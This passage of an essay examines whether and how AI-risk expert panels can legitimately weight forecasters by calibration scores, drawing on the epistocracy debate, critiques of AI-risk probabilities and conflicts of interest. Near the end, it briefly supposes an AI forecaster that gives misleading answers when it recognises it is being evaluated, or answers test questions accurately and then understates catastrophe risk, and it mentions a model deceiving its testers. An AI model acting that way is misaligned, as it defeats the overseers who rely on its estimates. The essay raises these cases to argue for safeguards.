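Accuracy still matters on this account. Estlund points out that if fairness were enough, we could replace elections with coin flips, which give everyone an equal chance of influencing the result. He prefers the example of a jury trial, whose verdict people should respect even when it is wrong, partly because trials are a reasonably good way to find the truth. The same reasoning counts against defending equal weights only on the grounds that they are fair. Drawing one expert's name from a hat would also be fair, but it would give a government little reason to rely on that expert. A calibration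 test could have the kind of authority a trial has if people on every side could recognise it as a decent way to find good judges of AI risk, but at present they can't agree that it is.

Caplan answered in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's standard would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system. The same problem arises with AI panels, because some reasonable person will object to any way of weighting the experts, including equally. An organiser can still compare how serious the objections are.

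### Competence as a condition for influence

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. In The National Interest's *Against Democracy*, he compares voters to jurors, arguing that both owe a competent decision to the people they can deprive of property, liberty or even life.

Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes Brennan's reply to Estlund, in which he claims only that incompetence is a reason to withhold power, not that expertise entitles anyone to it. For a panel, this supports a cut-off better than it supports weights proportional to scores. An organiser can tell people who scored below 0.01 that their ranges failed badly, without claiming that someone who scored 0.9 deserves three times the influence of someone who scored 0.3.

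But a competence test can also select for other traits. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens compare knowledge to statins, which lower the risk of heart disease even though people who take them can have a higher average risk than people who don't, because people at high risk are the ones who start taking them. Knowledge might likewise help each person vote well while the people who acquire it differ from everyone else in ways that make them vote worse. On an AI panel, people who do well on short-run questions may have learned to expect next year to look much like this one. That habit could improve their test scores but make them worse at forecasting an unprecedented event. Ingham and Wiens claim only that we have no good reason to expect the more competent to do better, not that the less competent do.

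Brennan (2016) also proposed a "simulated oracle", which lets everyone vote. Citizens state their preferences, take a test of basic political knowledge and give their demographic details. Statisticians then estimate what a population with the same demographics would want if it were better informed. A panel of AI experts could similarly keep each camp's share of the panel fixed and estimate what its members would say if they had all scored well. This adjustment would probably have changed little in the 2022 tournament, because accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. It would at least avoid the large swings that come from putting nearly all the weight on one or two people.

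### Who writes the test

The journalist Sean Illing objected in an interview with Brennan that whoever defines competence has immense power, and he pointed out that Southern states once used literacy tests to stop black Americans from voting. Brennan agreed that abuse was a worry. Against Professional Philosophy's *Philosophy Ripped From The Headlines!, Issue #12, 2 (August 2018)* (2018) reprints the interview.

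Gibbons, in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, calls this "selection capture". He quotes the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who points out that a government would have to choose the questions, decide how much each one counts and set the level of knowledge required, and could abuse its power at every step. The organisers of an AI panel make the same choices, and their choice of questions can decide the result even if they are honest.

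Gibbons thinks capture is harder than critics suppose, because opponents can challenge an unfair test in court or help their supporters to pass it. Both remedies could be adapted for AI. Risk theorists could practise giving well-calibrated ranges without changing their minds about catastrophe, and an organiser could offer every camp the same training. Expert panels have no court, so the organiser would have to set up an independent appeals process. Gibbons adds that if the danger of capture counts against epistocracy, it also counts against many other institutions. Equal weighting is also open to capture, because somebody still chooses the panel.

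### Advising and ruling

The comparison with voting is limited because a panel advises rather than rules. Citizens denied the vote lose their share of power over laws they must obey, whereas an expert with zero weight loses influence over one estimate and can still vote, publish a dissent and lobby the minister. We also don't usually think experts have a right to equal influence over an estimate, as citizens have a right to an equal vote. If the government remains free to reject the pooled estimate, weighting experts by their scores doesn't give any of them the authority to rule.

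That changes if a law ties action to the panel's estimate. Suppose a legislature requires licences for new AI models whenever the estimate exceeds 1%. With the two groups from the 2023 study, equal weights would trigger the requirement, but putting 98% of the weight on the sceptics wouldn't. Whoever designed the test would then have effectively decided whether companies need licences. Something similar can happen without a law if officials treat the estimate as settled. The more automatically a decision follows from the estimate, the more the weights need approval from people accountable to the public, as well as from the experts.

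### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no weighting can make these probabilities a legitimate basis for policy. They start from the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability therefore have to explain where it came from. Insurers can point to past accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no similar events to count and no reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their numbers as guesses.

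Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record can show whose guess is better. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. They calculate that distinguishing the two would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors. A forecaster could therefore overestimate the probability of rare disasters many times over and still have an excellent record.

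Those totals are so large because few of the imagined events are rare. If an organiser asked 300 independent questions about very unlikely events and none of the events happened, someone who had always said 1% would seem to have guessed too high, since a true 1% chance would produce that record only about 5% of the time. So people can be tested on rare events in general. But nobody could write 300 questions about events that closely resemble human extinction from AI, and this lack of similar events is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

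The best reply is that officials who refuse to use a stated probability will rely on an unstated one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe whose damage the government values at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance without it is above 0.2%. An official who accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is assuming that the chance is lower, and nobody can criticise an assumption that the official never states. One reader of the essay similarly objected that if the probabilities are too unreliable to use, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary.

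This reply shows that a government needs some judgment of the risk, but not that the panel's judgment is good. A government might also reject the rule because it gives extra weight to freedom or doubts that the rule would work. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Where such policies are enough, a government hardly needs the pool. For a burdensome measure that makes sense only if the risk is high, it needs some estimate, and a published one with reasons is better than a private guess. But the government would struggle to justify such a measure to the public with a weighted number alone.

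Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, and they can't learn this from a single probability of catastrophe. A panel could instead estimate the risk with and without the measure. A fall from 2% to 1% would justify a more burdensome measure than a fall from 20% to 19.9% would.

### Money, secrets and campaigns

Many machine-learning engineers own shares in companies that could lose money if a panel reports a high risk. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports sponsored by drug companies. The two groups may have studied different drugs, so bias needn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough that readers would want to know who pays the experts.

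Seed questions won't reveal this kind of bias if it affects only the target question, and the engineers may not notice it themselves. Publishing members' interests and calculating the pool with and without those who have a financial stake is better than excluding them all, because exclusion would remove many of the people who know most about AI. If eight company employees say 1% and twelve other experts say 8%, the average is 5.2% with the employees and 8% without them, and readers can judge how much the difference matters.

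Insiders are a separate problem because they may already know the answers. Somebody who has seen an unreleased model's benchmark scores isn't forecasting them. An insider who knew the answers to all the seed questions could give extremely narrow ranges around them, and so get a good score for statistical accuracy and a far higher informativeness score than anyone else. Organisers can reduce this advantage by not scoring employees on questions about their own company.

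Secret knowledge may also be relevant to the target question, for example if an engineer has seen an unreleased model deceive its testers. The engineer may be right to give a higher estimate but unable to explain why, and Narayanan and Kapoor would consider the missing explanation a serious defect in any number meant to guide policy. Workshop participants in Jackson and colleagues' report on AI risk modeling suggested tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the broad findings and trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details. They also discussed legal protection for people who disclose risks, and an independent body that could receive confidential reports, as NASA's reporting system does for aviation. Arrangements like these could let someone outside the company check the engineer's reasons.

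Campaigners on either side may exaggerate their estimates, and concentrated weights make this more effective. On a panel of twenty with equal weights, someone who answers 40% instead of 20% raises the pooled estimate by one percentage point. If that person had 98% of the weight, the same change would raise it by 19.6 points. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in the AI safety community a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause. A company executive could have just as much reason to give a low one. Organisers could limit the damage by capping each person's weight and collecting the target estimates before anyone learns their score.

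AI systems now score well enough on ordinary forecasting questions to earn substantial weight. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because the systems estimating the risk would have the same basic design as those that might cause it. A system that recognised it was being evaluated might also give misleading answers. Much like a campaigner, a system with harmful aims could answer the seed questions accurately and then give a falsely low estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The case for a safeguard doesn't depend on assuming that current systems do this.

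Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, worries about accurate forecasting systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. He notes that people often use predictions to shape the future, and that experts and decision-makers also benefit from working through a forecast together. An organiser could meet some of these concerns by publishing the AI systems' estimates separately and giving them no weight in the pool for 2100. This loses some information if the systems are honest and better than people at judging the risk. But Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of AI estimates even when the systems forecast as well as people, so including them could reduce trust in the panel by more than the extra accuracy would justify.

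### Four ways to use the weights

How much agreement and openness a weighting needs depends on how the organisers use it. They could publish one official number, publish a weighted pool beside an equally weighted one, make a separate pool for each camp, or use the weights only for short-run questions.

| Use | Consent | Disclosure | Right of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official number | Every camp accepts the questions and scoring before the test, and elected officials approve how the government will use the result | Questions, answers, weights, interests and reasons, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the calculation | An independent body can order corrections or withdraw the number |
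| Weighted pool beside an equal one | Experts accept both calculations in advance | Both results with equal prominence, and the weight of each expert | Outsiders can submit objections, which the organiser publishes with a reply |
| Separate pools for each camp | Experts choose their own camp or agree to their placement | The definition and size of each camp, and the range of views inside it | Members can change camp before the test or publish a dissent afterwards |
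| Weights for short-run questions only | Experts accept the scoring rule and the limit on its use | Forecasts and scores, updated as questions resolve | Experts can dispute the recorded answer to a question |

A single official number is the hardest option for everyone to accept. If the test puts 98% of the weight on the sceptics, the public sees only the resulting 0.5%. The worried experts could reasonably complain that nobody has shown that the test measures skill at judging catastrophe. If AI questions had produced 19.8% instead, the sceptics could make the same complaint. Getting every camp's consent would also be hard. Jackson and colleagues note that broad participation can make a process more legitimate, but can also make agreement harder and allow strategic pressure. A camp that expected to lose could block the panel by rejecting every list of questions.

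Readers who see the two pooled estimates, 0.5% and 10%, side by side know that the answer depends mainly on how far they trust the test. If the estimates are close, hardly anyone has much to object to. If they are far apart, officials can pick whichever suits them, and people burdened by a strict policy or harmed by a weak one could reasonably object. Experts whom the organiser never invited could object to both estimates.

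Separate pools would show 0.12% and 20%. A risk theorist could then lose influence only to another member of the same camp, which makes a low score easier to accept. But a camp may have only five members, and the optimised weights could give one of them all the weight. If that person's views are unusual, the other four could reasonably object, so a cap on individual weights is especially important here. People who are both engineers and risk theorists may dislike having to choose a camp. An official who needs a single figure will still have to decide how much to trust each camp.

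The fourth use is the easiest to defend. An organiser would weight forecasts about the next year or two and report the estimates for 2100 unweighted. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence that somebody will predict later ones well, and they think lower-stakes policies need less justification. If the weights are bad, the next results will start to show it, and the organiser can change them. People who expect a sudden jump would have the main complaint. They could say that accurate short-run forecasts will reassure governments until it is too late to act, and the weights would not help with the decision that worries them most.

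The scores could also affect how people read the estimates for 2100, even without formal weighting. A newspaper might report that "the most accurate forecaster" puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, although that person earned the title by predicting company revenue. Organisers can make this less likely by publishing separate scores for each subject and not naming an overall winner.
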